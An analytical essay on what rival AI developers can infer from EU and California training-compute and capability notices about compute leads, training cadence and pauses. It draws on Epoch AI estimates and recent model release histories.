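A rival can learn a lot from a notice filed by a new entrant. Suppose the rival estimates that a company has used 3 × 10^24 FLOP, again with a standard deviation of 0.5. The rival then sees a 16 per cent chance that the company has crossed 10^25, so a notice carries 2.7 bits of information and raises the central estimate almost sixfold, to 1.8 × 10^25. The EU threshold is therefore useful for watching new entrants, though nearly useless for watching OpenAI, as long as the rival can rule out that the company filed because it had modified someone else's model. Epoch AI finds lesser-known developers largely through leaderboards and download counts, so a company that appears in neither could reach 10^25 before outsiders noticed.

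Secretive firms with large data centers are harder to judge. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists an estimate that Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data center, or about 105,000 H100-equivalents. If those chips trained as efficiently as the H100s in the earlier calculation, the site could pass 10^26 operations in four weeks. A satellite image can't show whether it is training one large model, many small ones, or none, and a notice would help settle that. But a company that trains and sells only in China has no reason to send a notice to Brussels or publish one in California, so the rules often don't cover the developers about whom rivals would learn most.

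Unreleased models are the remaining case, because most outside estimates begin with a release. Epoch AI's *AI Models* database generally adds major models within two weeks of launch, once benchmark scores and perhaps some technical details are available. Before a release, a rival can still make an estimate from the company's past training runs and chip fleet. For OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic, that is enough to expect any new flagship model to use far more than 10^25 FLOP, and very probably more than 10^26. A notice during training would add little to a rival's estimate of the compute, but it could reveal the model's existence months before anyone outside the company could try it.

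## Does a notice hide the size of the lead?

A notice mostly hides the size of the lead. Once two developers have crossed the same threshold, their notices look identical, whether one has used twice or fifty times as much training compute as the other. In Epoch AI's mid-2025 list of 33 models above 10^25 FLOP, the estimates were 1.0 × 10^25 for Inflection-2 and 4.6 × 10^26 for Grok-3. A rival who knew only that both had crossed the EU's threshold would have missed this 46-fold difference.

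Suppose a rival applies the prior from the earlier illustration, centred on 6.3 × 10^25 FLOP, to each of two developers and treats them as independent. The rival's best guess is that they are level, give or take a factor of five. If both then give notice at 10^26 FLOP, the margin shrinks to a factor of 2.4, because the rival can rule out cases in which either is below the threshold. The rival still cannot tell which is ahead. If only one gives notice, and the rival can trust the other's silence, the central estimate becomes a 6.5-fold lead for the one that has crossed. The rival therefore learns most about a lead from a notice when the other developer has not yet given one.

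The documents California requires don't have to give compute figures, so they can also hide later changes. If one company goes on to train a model ten times larger while another stops at the threshold, their frameworks and transparency reports don't have to show the difference.

### What two crossing dates add

A rival who knows when each developer crossed can do better. Suppose developer A crosses 10^26 in January and developer B crosses it in October. A reached that level of compute nine months earlier, so its lead at that level is nine months. To express the lead as a ratio, the rival has to guess how much A has scaled up since January. If A's largest training run grows g-fold a year and the crossings are Δ years apart, then in October:

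A's compute / B's compute = g^Δ

If A grows fivefold a year, the ratio is 5^0.75, or about 3.3. B's growth rate doesn't affect this figure, because B is at the threshold in October by definition, but it does affect the ratio afterwards. If B also grows fivefold a year, the ratio stays at 3.3, and B reaches A's October level the following July.

Epoch AI's latest measured growth rate is also fivefold a year, which means a doubling every 5.2 months. The 90 per cent interval for that rate is four to six times a year, which would put A's lead between 2.8-fold and 3.8-fold. Uncertainty about the industry trend therefore makes little difference to the answer.

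Applying an industry trend to one company is riskier. Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model in Epoch AI's data above 10^26. If xAI had followed the fivefold trend, its largest run would have nearly doubled to about 9 × 10^26 by July, when it released Grok 4. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 used 5 × 10^26, only about a tenth more than Grok-3.

Companies also increase their compute at different rates. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. If A's training runs grew threefold a year and B's fourfold, A would have a 2.3-fold lead in October, and B would overtake it a little under three years later. No further notice at the same threshold would show the lead shrinking.

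The formula also assumes that compute grows smoothly through the threshold, but developers often jump well past it. Claude Opus 4 came out about three months after Grok-3, so a rival who treated the release dates as crossing dates would have inferred that xAI had a 1.5-fold lead in compute. By Epoch AI's estimates, the lead was threefold, because Grok-3 had far overshot the threshold. The Opus 4 estimate is speculative, so the true ratio could be quite different, but the release dates could not have revealed the overshoot.

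### Delays between crossing and notice

A rival usually sees the date of a notice and has to guess when the developer crossed the threshold. If two developers give notice nine months apart and both took equally long to do so, they also crossed the threshold nine months apart. If one took longer than the other, the gap between the crossings differs from nine months by the amount shown in the table.

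| Largest difference between the two delays | Possible lag between crossings | A's lead in compute, at fivefold growth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 9 months | 3.3× |
| Two weeks | 8.5 to 9.5 months | 3.1× to 3.6× |
| Three months | 6 to 12 months | 2.2× to 5× |
| Six months | 3 to 15 months | 1.5× to 7.5× |

The extremes are unlikely, because one developer would have to give notice as early as possible and the other as late as possible. If each notice is equally likely to come at any point in a three-month window, the standard deviation of the lag is only 1.2 months, and A's lead is probably between 2.8-fold and 3.9-fold.

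The two weeks in the EU's deadline can start at very different stages of a project, even though the deadline looks like the second row of the table. One developer may file two months before training because it already knows how large the run will be. Another may expect to stay below the threshold and discover near the end of the run that it won't. Epoch AI finds that the training time of frontier language models has grown by about 1.4 times a year since 2020 and could reach nine months by around 2027, after which longer runs probably stop making economic sense. With runs that long, two developers who started training on the same day could file about eleven months apart, and a rival who saw only the filing dates would infer a large lead that didn't exist.

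A new law hides differences in when developers crossed its threshold before it took effect. California's duties began on 1 January 2026, so a large developer that crossed 10^26 in February 2025 and another that crossed it that December owed their frameworks on the same day, and the frameworks' dates would show no lag. Comparing dates works only for developers who cross after the rule takes effect, and most of the leading companies had probably crossed 10^26 before then.

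### How far the threshold is below the frontier

A threshold separates two developers only from when the first crosses it until the second does. If both developers' compute grows fivefold a year, a follower with half the leader's compute crosses about five months later, one with a tenth crosses 17 months later, and one with a fiftieth crosses 29 months later. A threshold close to the largest current training run can therefore separate leaders from followers for a year or two.

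Grok 4, the largest publicly known run, used about 50 times the EU's compute threshold and five times California's. A company could train a model with a thirtieth of Grok 4's compute and still have to notify the EU. If the frontier has kept growing fivefold a year since Grok 4's release in July 2025, the largest runs are now more than 400 times the EU's threshold and more than 40 times California's. Reliable evidence that a company had not crossed California's threshold of 10^26 would then imply that the leader had used more than 40 times as much compute, which a rival would usually know already.

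Forecasts suggest that just as many models will soon exceed California's threshold. Epoch AI's median projection is 235 notable models above 10^26 by 2030, with 61 in its conservative scenario and 528 in its aggressive one. It expects far fewer near the frontier. If the historical trend continues, 11 notable models in 2030 will use more than a tenth of the compute of the largest run, compared with a past median of three a year. A threshold that rose with the frontier, at a tenth of the largest run, would therefore cover only a small group each year, and a rival who learned of a crossing would know that the developer was within a factor of ten of the leader's compute.

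No current law has a threshold that moves in this way. The EU's can be changed, but the Act has no formula for changing it automatically. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a proposal by Erben and colleagues to raise the EU threshold to 10^26 and review it periodically. That would shorten the list of covered models but do little to distinguish the leaders from one another. A threshold that distinguished them would need to be around 10^27. No developer is publicly known to have trained a model that large, so rivals would still learn something from a public notice.

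### Why a compute lead isn't a capability lead

Even an exact figure for a compute lead would leave open whose model is better. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains the usual way to combine compute with better methods:

effective compute = training compute × efficiency gain

The efficiency gain is the factor by which better algorithms or data reduce the compute needed for a given level of ability. If B's methods are 3.3 times as efficient as A's, B offsets all of A's lead in the example. How long B would need to improve that much depends on the yearly rate of progress, and estimates of that rate vary widely.

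Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, focuses mainly on the computing that a finished model needs to perform a fixed task, and combines an estimate of that with three based on training. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, used 809 models released between late 2022 and early 2025 to estimate the progress that developers had in common. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) includes a search for models that matched an earlier model's ability with less training compute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* relies on a 2024 study. The highest figure comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which tracks how quickly the minimum compute for a given level of ability falls.

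| Estimate | Yearly efficiency gain | Time to gain a factor of 3.3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tadepalli, pooled estimate | 2.5× | 16 months |
| Mertens and colleagues, shared progress | about 3.5× (7.5× over the period studied) | 12 months |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 2× to 6× | 8 to 21 months |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, median of direct comparisons | 10× (range 2× to 400×) | 6 months |
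| Epoch AI, best guess | 10× (80 per cent interval 2× to 50×) | 6 months |
| MIRI, catch-up progress | 60× | 3.5 months |

*The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score drops five- to tenfold a year for frontier models, though cheaper hardware and market forces account for part of the drop.

A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* pointed out that the 60-fold estimate depends heavily on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, which many people believe used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods. This is a good reason not to use 60-fold as the rate of progress at the frontier. But a rival comparing two developers still needs to allow for the possibility that the leader is inefficient, because a compute lead is most misleading in that case.

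The comparison also depends on when each model was trained. Suppose methods become ten times more efficient each year across the industry. B's October run at 10^26 FLOP then has as much effective compute as a run of 5.6 × 10^26 FLOP would have had in January. If A's newest model is still the one that crossed the threshold in January and didn't go far beyond it, B probably has the better model, despite crossing nine months later. A would regain its lead by training a larger model with the new methods, but a rival can't tell from any notice whether A has done so.

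Mertens and colleagues also provide the best evidence for treating a compute lead as a capability lead. They attribute 80 to 90 per cent of the performance of the best models to training compute. But the compute of those models grew about 5,000-fold over the study period, so we would expect compute to dominate. Two leading companies at the same moment may differ only by a factor of three. In the study's regression, a 3.3-fold lead would raise a score of 50 per cent on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, to about 60 per cent. After allowing for release period, models at the 90th percentile got 41 times as much out of their compute as models at the 10th percentile from the same developer, a far larger difference than A's advantage.

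Some improvements help large developers more than small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that modern language models were about 8 times as efficient as the older LSTM design at 10^15 FLOP and, by extrapolation, more than 20,000 times as efficient at 10^23. If new methods work this way, a compute lead produces a larger capability lead than the compute ratio suggests. However, the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, so the larger figure is an extrapolation across five orders of magnitude.

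#### Training after pre-training

GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 on many tasks despite probably using less training compute, because OpenAI put more effort into reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from rewards for success. Epoch AI estimates that these techniques let a developer cut pre-training compute roughly tenfold without losing performance. In its rough illustration, GPT-4.5 took about $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of later training, and a model with $20 million of pre-training and the same spending on later training could match it. OpenAI could have applied the same methods to a larger model, but that would have required more time and experiments than competition allowed.

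A developer can use more training compute than a rival and gain little capability from it. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, said he believed OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet. GPT-5 later matched Grok 4, which had come out about a month earlier, with around a fifth of the training compute. That would put GPT-5 at about 10^26 FLOP, close enough to California's threshold that whether it crossed could depend on small differences in how compute is counted. A rival who ranked the two developers by compute would have put xAI well ahead of OpenAI, even though their models performed about equally well.

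#### Computing at the time of use

Training thresholds don't count the compute a finished model uses to answer a question, but that compute can replace a great deal of training. *Beyond Training* suggests that a model trained with 10^24 FLOP could, by reasoning for longer or trying a problem many times, reach an ability that would otherwise take 10^26 FLOP of training. The EU would receive no notification for that model, even though 10^26 FLOP is ten times its threshold.

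The size of a company's chip fleet also matters for this reason, and training compute doesn't measure it. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 OpenAI split its computing about evenly between research and development and serving its products. A company that trains a smaller model but can run it longer on each hard problem may have the more capable system.

#### Learning from a rival's model

In distillation, a developer trains its own model on the outputs of a stronger one. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that this can reduce the compute a developer needs severalfold, but probably not tenfold if the new model has to match the original across a broad range of skills. When DeepSeek distilled its R1 model into one with 32 billion parameters, the new model scored 94 per cent on a mathematics benchmark, compared with R1's 97, but only 62 per cent on graduate-level science questions,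 compared with R1's 72. A distilled version with 1.5 billion parameters still scored 84 per cent in mathematics, but only 34 in science.

R1 shows how a threshold can exaggerate a gap. Epoch AI estimates its training compute at 4 × 10^24 FLOP and, much more speculatively, puts OpenAI's earlier o1 at 4 × 10^25. The EU's threshold lies between the two estimates, so a notice would have identified o1 but not R1, even though R1 came close to o1 on some benchmarks.

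The wider industry shows a similar pattern. Many leading open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, come from Chinese companies with far less compute than their American competitors. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined. If training runs differed as much as spending, and training compute grew fivefold a year, a tenfold gap would mean a lag of about 17 months. Yet Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of only four months on its index of benchmark results. Some of these models may do better on benchmarks than in real use, and spending is only a rough measure of the size of a training run, but the measured lag is still much shorter than the spending gap would suggest.

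### What a rival would still need

In the January and October example, if notices were reliable and at most three months late, a rival could infer that A had reached 10^26 between six and twelve months before B. If A had kept scaling up at the industry's pace, its largest run by October was probably two to five times the size of B's. The rival would have to test the models to find out which was better.

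Benchmarks compare developers' models directly, although which model leads can depend on the skill tested. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 166 points on the overall index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 164. On software engineering alone, Fable led by 167 to 164. The best overall score has been rising by 14 points a year, so a two-point lead equals about seven weeks of progress. Such conversions are rough. At that rate, the average eight-point gap between open-weight and closed models would equal seven months, but Epoch AI measured four.

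Benchmarks can also miss the abilities that matter most to a rival. In May 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that China was six to twelve months behind the United States in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later, the Chinese company Moonshot released a model that rivalled Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on key benchmarks, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Both can be true, since a model may match its competitors on general tests and still be much worse at breaking into computers. Outsiders also can't run benchmarks on a model that a company keeps to itself.

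For unreleased models, a rival can track the developer's hardware instead. Satellite images, building permits and power use give a fair idea of a data center's size, and financial filings help show who rents the chips. These sources don't always show which developer has more compute. Epoch AI's central estimates for the end of 2025 put OpenAI slightly ahead of Google DeepMind, but DeepMind's 90 per cent interval, from 1.0 to 2.5 million H100-equivalents, contains all of OpenAI's.

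Power use alone also can't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites classifiers that recognise AI training with 95 per cent accuracy, but they need data from inside the computing cluster, which a cloud provider has but a rival usually doesn't. A notice would confirm at least one run above the threshold, but the rival would still need to know how many chips the company had assigned to the run, and for how long, to work out how far above the threshold it was.

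## Do repeated notices reveal how often a developer trains?

Repeated notices would reveal how often a developer trains if rivals could see the dates. If the developer trains at regular intervals, a rival could use about five notices to estimate how often it starts or finishes a run large enough to cross the threshold, and to predict the next notice to within about six weeks. An irregular schedule would reveal much less. As of December 2026, however, the EU keeps its filings confidential, and California's public reports follow product releases, which can be several times as frequent as new training runs.

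### What the date adds

A rival may be certain that a developer will cross the threshold in the coming year but have no idea when. If all 26 two-week periods are equally likely, learning which one contains the notice adds log2 26, or about 4.7 bits. In the earlier illustration, learning that a developer had crossed 10^25 FLOP added only 0.08 bits. For a leading developer, nearly all the information in a notice at the EU's threshold therefore comes from its date.

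A rival that already knows something about the schedule learns less from a notice. If it had narrowed the date to one quarter of the year, the notice would add 2.7 bits of information.

The rival wants to know when training happened, and the date of the notice is only a rough guide. Suppose the notice is equally likely to come in any of the first six two-week periods, counting from the start of training. The date then gives the rival about 2.3 bits of information about when training started, roughly half of what it would learn if every notice came as soon as training started.

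### Estimating the cadence

Say a developer gives notice in months 0, 4, 9, 13 and 18. The gaps between notices are 4, 5, 4 and 5 months, with a mean of 4.5 and a standard deviation of about 0.6, so a rival can expect the next notice around month 22 or 23. Allowing for the small sample of four gaps, the 90 per cent range is month 21 to month 24.

This works because the gaps are even. If the developer started runs at random moments, with the same average of one every 4.5 months, the next notice could come almost immediately or more than a year later. The rival's estimate of the average would also be poor, because the relative error of the estimated rate would fall only as one over the square root of the number of notices. Reducing the error to 25 per cent would take 16 notices, or about six years at this pace. Reducing it to 10 per cent would take 100 notices, or more than 37 years, and the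 developer would have changed its methods many times by then.

| After notices in months 0, 4, 9, 13 and 18 | Regular schedule | Random arrivals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average gap, 90 per cent range | 3.8 to 5.2 months | 2.3 to 13 months |
| Next notice, 90 per cent range | month 21 to month 24 | month 18.2 to month 31.5, if the true average is 4.5 months |
| Information in the next date, to the nearest two weeks | 2.5 bits | 4.7 bits |

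The rival can use the notices themselves to judge which column applies. If notices arrived at random, four gaps this even would occur only about once in 460 tries, so these five notices are already good evidence that the developer keeps to a schedule. After that, the rival learns little from a notice that arrives on time and more from a late one.

Late notices need not distort this estimate much. If every notice comes two months after the run starts, the gaps between notices still match the gaps between runs. If the delay varies randomly over a three-month window, the standard deviation of the gaps in the example rises from 0.6 to about 1.35 months. The average gap changes much less, because it depends only on the first and last dates.

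Missing notices are worse, especially for a developer that trains at irregular intervals. If half of its runs never lead to a visible notice, it looks exactly like a developer that trains half as often, however long a rival watches. If the developer trains regularly, the rival would see a nine-month gap among several of four or five months and could guess that a notice was missing.

The rival can also estimate how many large runs overlap. On average, the number of runs in progress equals the length of a run divided by the gap between starts. If a run starts every 4.5 months, the developer averages 1.3 runs at a time when each takes six months, and two when each takes nine. This estimate helps a rival who knows the size of the developer's chip fleet, because overlap limits how much of the fleet any one run can use.

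### Growth from two thresholds

Repeated notices at a single threshold don't reveal whether a developer's training runs are getting larger. A developer whose five runs each used 2 × 10^25 FLOP would produce the same notice dates as one whose five runs grew from 2 × 10^25 to 10^27 FLOP.

Two thresholds do allow an estimate. If they are a factor of ten apart and the developer crosses them m months apart, then:

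yearly growth factor = 10^(12/m)

If a developer crosses 10^25 FLOP and then 10^26 FLOP 20 months later, its training compute has grown about fourfold a year, or doubled every six months. If the rival could be wrong about the interval by three months either way, growth could be between 3.3-fold and 5.1-fold a year.

The formula assumes that each run lands just past its threshold, which real runs don't do. Past models show how much this can matter, using release dates in place of notice dates. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, released in March 2024, used 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Its central estimate for Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, is 1.5 × 10^26. The releases were 14.6 months apart, so the formula gives growth of 6.6-fold a year, and the compute estimates give 6.3-fold. These figures are close partly by luck, because the models overshot the 10^25 and 10^26 thresholds by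 about the same proportion. Epoch AI thinks Opus 4 probably used between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 FLOP, so growth could have been anywhere from 2.6-fold to 8-fold a year, and the model may not have crossed 10^26 at all.

xAI is a much worse fit. It released Grok-2, at an estimated 3.0 × 10^25 FLOP, in August 2024 and Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, six months later. The formula gives growth of a hundredfold a year. A rival who believed it would have expected a run of 10^28 FLOP by February 2026, but no run above even 10^27 had become public months after that date. xAI had made a single big jump when its new data center came into use, and its next model, Grok 4, used only about a tenth more compute.

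The leading companies had probably crossed both thresholds before the laws took effect, so only newer developers can still produce such a pair of dates. Even for them, rivals would see at most the second date, because the EU filing at 10^25 is confidential.

### When the notices stop

A rival who has been receiving notices can also learn from their absence. Take the irregular developer again, with random arrivals averaging one every 4.5 months. If it is still training, the chance of nine months without a notice is e^(−9/4.5), or about 0.14. If it stopped after its last notice, the chance is 1. A rival who began with a 10 per cent belief in a stop should therefore raise it to:

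0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.135) ≈ 0.45

So after nine months without a notice, the odds are about even. For the developer with regular gaps, the same silence is close to conclusive, as the table shows. The figures for the regular schedule account for the rival having only four gaps to estimate from.

| Months since the last notice | Belief in a stop, random arrivals | Belief in a stop, regular schedule |
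| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 18% | 10% |
| 4.5 | 23% | 18% |
| 6 | 30% | 68% |
| 9 | 45% | 97% |
| 12 | 62% | 99% |

Until the next notice is due, the rival learns less from the regular developer's silence than from the irregular one's, because it doesn't yet expect a notice from the regular developer. If no notice comes, then within six weeks of the due date the rival goes from mild doubt to thinking it more likely than not that the developer has stopped.

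Small flaws in the reporting greatly weaken this conclusion. If each notice from the regular developer has a one-in-ten chance of staying hidden, the probability after nine quiet months that the developer has stopped training is only about 66 per cent, instead of 97.

The timing of the filing also affects how soon a rival learns of a pause. A developer could file its plan with the EU in month 18 and abandon the run in month 19. A rival relying on notices would see no sign of this until the next notice failed to appear around month 23, about four months late. If the developer kept filing plans and cancelling them, the rival could not tell from the notices that the runs had been cancelled.

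### Other reasons for silence

The calculation so far assumes that the developer is either training as before or has stopped. But a developer can stop sending notices while its research continues at full speed.

A developer may train often without sending new notices, most likely because it keeps improving a model it already has. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, January 2026) reported that OpenAI had used GPT-4o as the base for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, and attributed the gains in those models to increasing amounts of reinforcement learning. The European Commission's guidelines treat such training as part of the same model's lifecycle, so it needs no new notification. OpenAI could have increased its spending on this training every quarter without rivals learning of it from notices.

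A developer can also train a new model with less compute than its last one. Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5. If GPT-4.5 was above 10^26 FLOP and GPT-5 below it, a rival watching only that threshold would have seen OpenAI's notices stop while OpenAI was preparing its next flagship. Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more compute than GPT-4.5, so the notices would probably have resumed with GPT-6.

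Sometimes a developer doesn't have enough chips for a large pre-training run. Transformer quotes Andrew Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describing a trade-off between pre-training, later training and running finished models for users. For about a year that trade-off did not favour pre-training. Companies didn't have enough chips for both a much larger run and the experiments and products they needed, and few had enough computing in one place to carry out such a run efficiently. A rival that inferred a pause in large pre-training runs would be right, but it would be wrong to conclude that the developer had given up on making better models.

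Longer runs can also look like a pause. If the developer in the example runs its projects one after another and its training time grows at the industry's pace of 1.4 times a year, the 4.5-month gap between its notices will grow to 6.3 months after a year. Just before the notice arrived, a rival still expecting a 4.5-month gap would put the chance of a pause at 76 per cent.

Notices tied to a release can be delayed for reasons unrelated to training. OpenAI held back GPT-6 Astra for more safety testing after finding that the model's hacking abilities might reach the "critical" level in the company's safety policy, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). A Californian transparency report, which is due at deployment, could have been delayed by the same amount. A series of notices could also end if, for instance, the Commission raised its threshold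 or the developer decided not to sell its next model in Europe.

These explanations limit how sure a rival can become that the developer has stopped. Suppose the rival initially puts a 10 per cent chance on a real stop and a 15 per cent chance on a switch to work that produces no notices. Both would produce total silence, so silence can't change their relative likelihood. The rival's belief in a stop therefore can't rise above 40 per cent, however long the silence lasts and however regular the developer's notices used to be.

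To get past that limit, the rival needs other evidence, and the best is probably the developer's products. If the notices stop but the company keeps releasing better models every couple of months, it is still training something.

### What two years of releases show

OpenAI and Anthropic release models so often that rivals already have a long series of dates to study. The table combines recent releases from OpenAI's dated public list with earlier launches. Notifications to the EU are confidential, so the last column is a judgement about whether OpenAI owed a new one.

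| Release | OpenAI model | What outsiders know about the base model | New EU notification? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 27 February 2025 | GPT-4.5 | New base | Before the duty applied |
| 14 April 2025 | GPT-4.1 | Little | Before the duty applied |
| 16 April 2025 | o3 and o4-mini | GPT-4o for o3 | Before the duty applied |
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 | Reportedly GPT-4o | Probably not |
| 12 November 2025 | GPT-5.1 | Reportedly GPT-4o | Probably not |
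| 11 December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | Reportedly GPT-4o | Probably not |
| 5 February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | Reportedly not fully retrained | Probably not |
| 5 March 2026 | GPT-5.4 | Reportedly not fully retrained | Probably not |
| 23 April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | Reportedly a new base | Almost certainly |
| 9 July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | Unclear | Unclear |
| 3 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI credits pre-training, among other things | Probably |
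| 22 September 2026 | GPT-6 Sol and Luna | Unclear | Unclear |
| 29 September 2026 | GPT-6.1 Sol | Unclear | Unclear |
| 26 October 2026 | GPT-6.1 Terra | Unclear | Unclear |
| 17 November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | Unclear | Unclear |

OpenAI released models on 15 dates in less than 21 months, or one every 45 days on average. The standard deviation of the gaps was 33 days, so the releases were nearly as irregular as random arrivals. The longest gap, before GPT-5, was 113 days. If releases came at random at this average rate, about one gap in twelve would be at least that long, so a rival had no good reason to interpret it as a pause.

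Anthropic has a similar record. It launched models on at least 14 dates from February 2025 (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) to November 2026 (Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2), or about one launch date every seven weeks.

New base models come much less often. GPT-5.5 was OpenAI's first fully retrained base since GPT-4.5, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5*. It came out nearly 14 months after GPT-4.5, with seven release dates in between. This fits what Kourabi and Patel reported about the GPT-5 series. However, some outside observers suspect that GPT-5.2 was larger than GPT-5, which would mean there was another pre-training run that few people noticed.

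GPT-4o was on the European market well before August 2025. If GPT-5 counts as the same model because it shares GPT-4o's base, OpenAI may have until August 2027 to bring it into compliance, and may not have had to notify the Commission about it when it came out. It is unknown whether the Commission would accept this reading.

The announcements are a poor guide to whether a model has a new base. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* (2026) calls the model "a new class of intelligence for real work". Less than three months later, OpenAI described GPT-5.6 as "frontier intelligence that scales with your ambition". Nobody could tell from these slogans which model had a new base.

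Performance also doesn't show whether the new models have a new base. Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, reported OpenAI's figures for a test of professional tasks, on which GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra at less than a third of the cost. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, both new models do better on demanding tasks while producing fewer tokens. More training on the old base could explain these gains, and so could a new, more efficient base.

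The later GPT-6 models followed Astra within 11 weeks. That is too quick for consecutive pre-training runs of several months each, but OpenAI could have run them in parallel or started them long before. It may also have distilled the smaller models from Astra. The European Commission defines "model" broadly because techniques such as distillation, compression and merging the weights of several models make it hard to say where one model ends and the next begins. A distilled Sol or Luna might therefore come under Astra's notification.

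### Would notices add anything to this?

Public EU notifications would show how often OpenAI does large training runs more accurately than its release dates do. Between August 2025, when the duty to notify began, and November 2026, OpenAI had twelve release dates. On the evidence above, it probably owed the Commission two new notifications, for GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. If so, a rival who assumed one large training run per release would have overestimated the number of large runs about sixfold. The number of notifications could well be higher, since GPT-5.6 or one of the smaller GPT-6 models may have had its own pre-training run, and a rival could find this out from the filings.

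OpenAI's hardware would have allowed many more runs. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI said it trained Astra on more than 100,000 graphics processors at its Stargate site in Texas. Even if each processor were no faster than an H100, OpenAI could cross California's threshold about a dozen times a year at this one site. A rival can't tell from the site's size alone whether OpenAI did so once or ten times.

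California's transparency reports would not help a rival much in working out how often a developer trains. They cover both new base models and reworked ones, and they appear roughly as often as releases do, so their dates add little to what a rival already knows from the release dates.

Analysts already try to judge a developer's pace from its releases. When Astra came out, Constellation Research wrote that OpenAI's cadence had "fallen off the breakneck pace" of its rivals. The last two gaps between releases before Astra were 77 and 56 days, compared with an average of about 52 days over the previous 14 months, so releases had slowed, but not dramatically. But part of the wait for Astra came from safety testing, and OpenAI then released models on four more dates in 11 weeks. It would have been wrong to infer from the quiet summer that OpenAI had paused training. An EU notification filed when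 OpenAI planned the Astra run would have prevented that mistake, if rivals could have seen it.

Even public filings wouldn't have made OpenAI predictable over this period. If GPT-4.5, GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each introduced a new base model, and release dates approximate filing dates, the gaps between filings would have been about 14 months and four months. A rival could conclude only that OpenAI had probably sped up, because the two gaps are so different. Real developers may rarely keep to a schedule as regular as the one in the illustration, since they change their plans when chips arrive late or a new method works.

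A rival counting notifications could also mistake an old model for a new one. If the Commission accepts a developer's argument that a model poses no systemic risk, the developer has to notify the Commission again when the relevant facts change substantially. Someone who obtained a log of submissions to the Commission would need to separate notifications from the incident reports, safety frameworks and requests for reassessment that companies send through the same system. The company names and dates on the notifications would then be enough to estimate how often each developer trains, even without the contents of the filings.

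Rivals could get the same information from the public list of systemic-risk models that the European Commission has to keep up to date. If the Commission added models promptly, a rival that saved a copy of the list every week could date each addition to within seven days. If the Commission added them late or in batches, those dates would be less precise.

### Models that stay inside the company

Release dates reveal nothing about a model that a company never releases. The public learned of Claude Mythos on 26 March 2026 from leaked drafts of a blog post. Anthropic announced it 12 days later, but only selected organisations could use it. A rival who counted only general releases would have seen no sign of this class of model until Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June, when the original training run was already many months old.

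If rivals could see notices for such runs, they could compare them with the developer's releases. Suppose a developer gives five notices in 18 months but releases models built on only three new base models. The other two runs may still be under way, or the developer may have cancelled them or kept the results for its own use. Rivals could narrow this down using the usual delay between notice and release. If that delay has been about ten months, a notice from month 9 with no release by month 24 probably belongs to a cancelled run or an internal model.

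Notices about models that never leave the company could add the most to what rivals know about how often a developer trains, but the law is also weakest for these models. The EU may not require any filing for them. California's confidential summaries of internal use normally follow a fixed schedule, so their dates would not show a rival when the developer trains.

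## What does a capability notice add to a compute notice?

A capability notice adds evidence that the training worked. A compute notice concerns only an input, often for a model that doesn't exist yet and could turn out badly. To give a capability notice, the developer normally has to test a model, or at least an early version of one. The test result depends on the model's data, methods and later training as well as on the size of the run.

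A capability notice is often more useful than a compute notice when it comes from a leading company, whose compute notices would surprise nobody. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced on 1 September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. Rivals could not have worked that out from any compute figure.

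A capability notice covers only one kind of ability, though, and like a compute notice, it usually doesn't show how far the model exceeded the threshold. The distance between two capability thresholds is also unknown. OpenAI first treated a model as "High" in cybersecurity in February 2026 and judged Astra to be "Critical", the next level up, just under seven months later. If these had been compute thresholds a factor of ten apart, a rival could have calculated a growth rate, but here it can conclude only that OpenAI moved up one level in that time.

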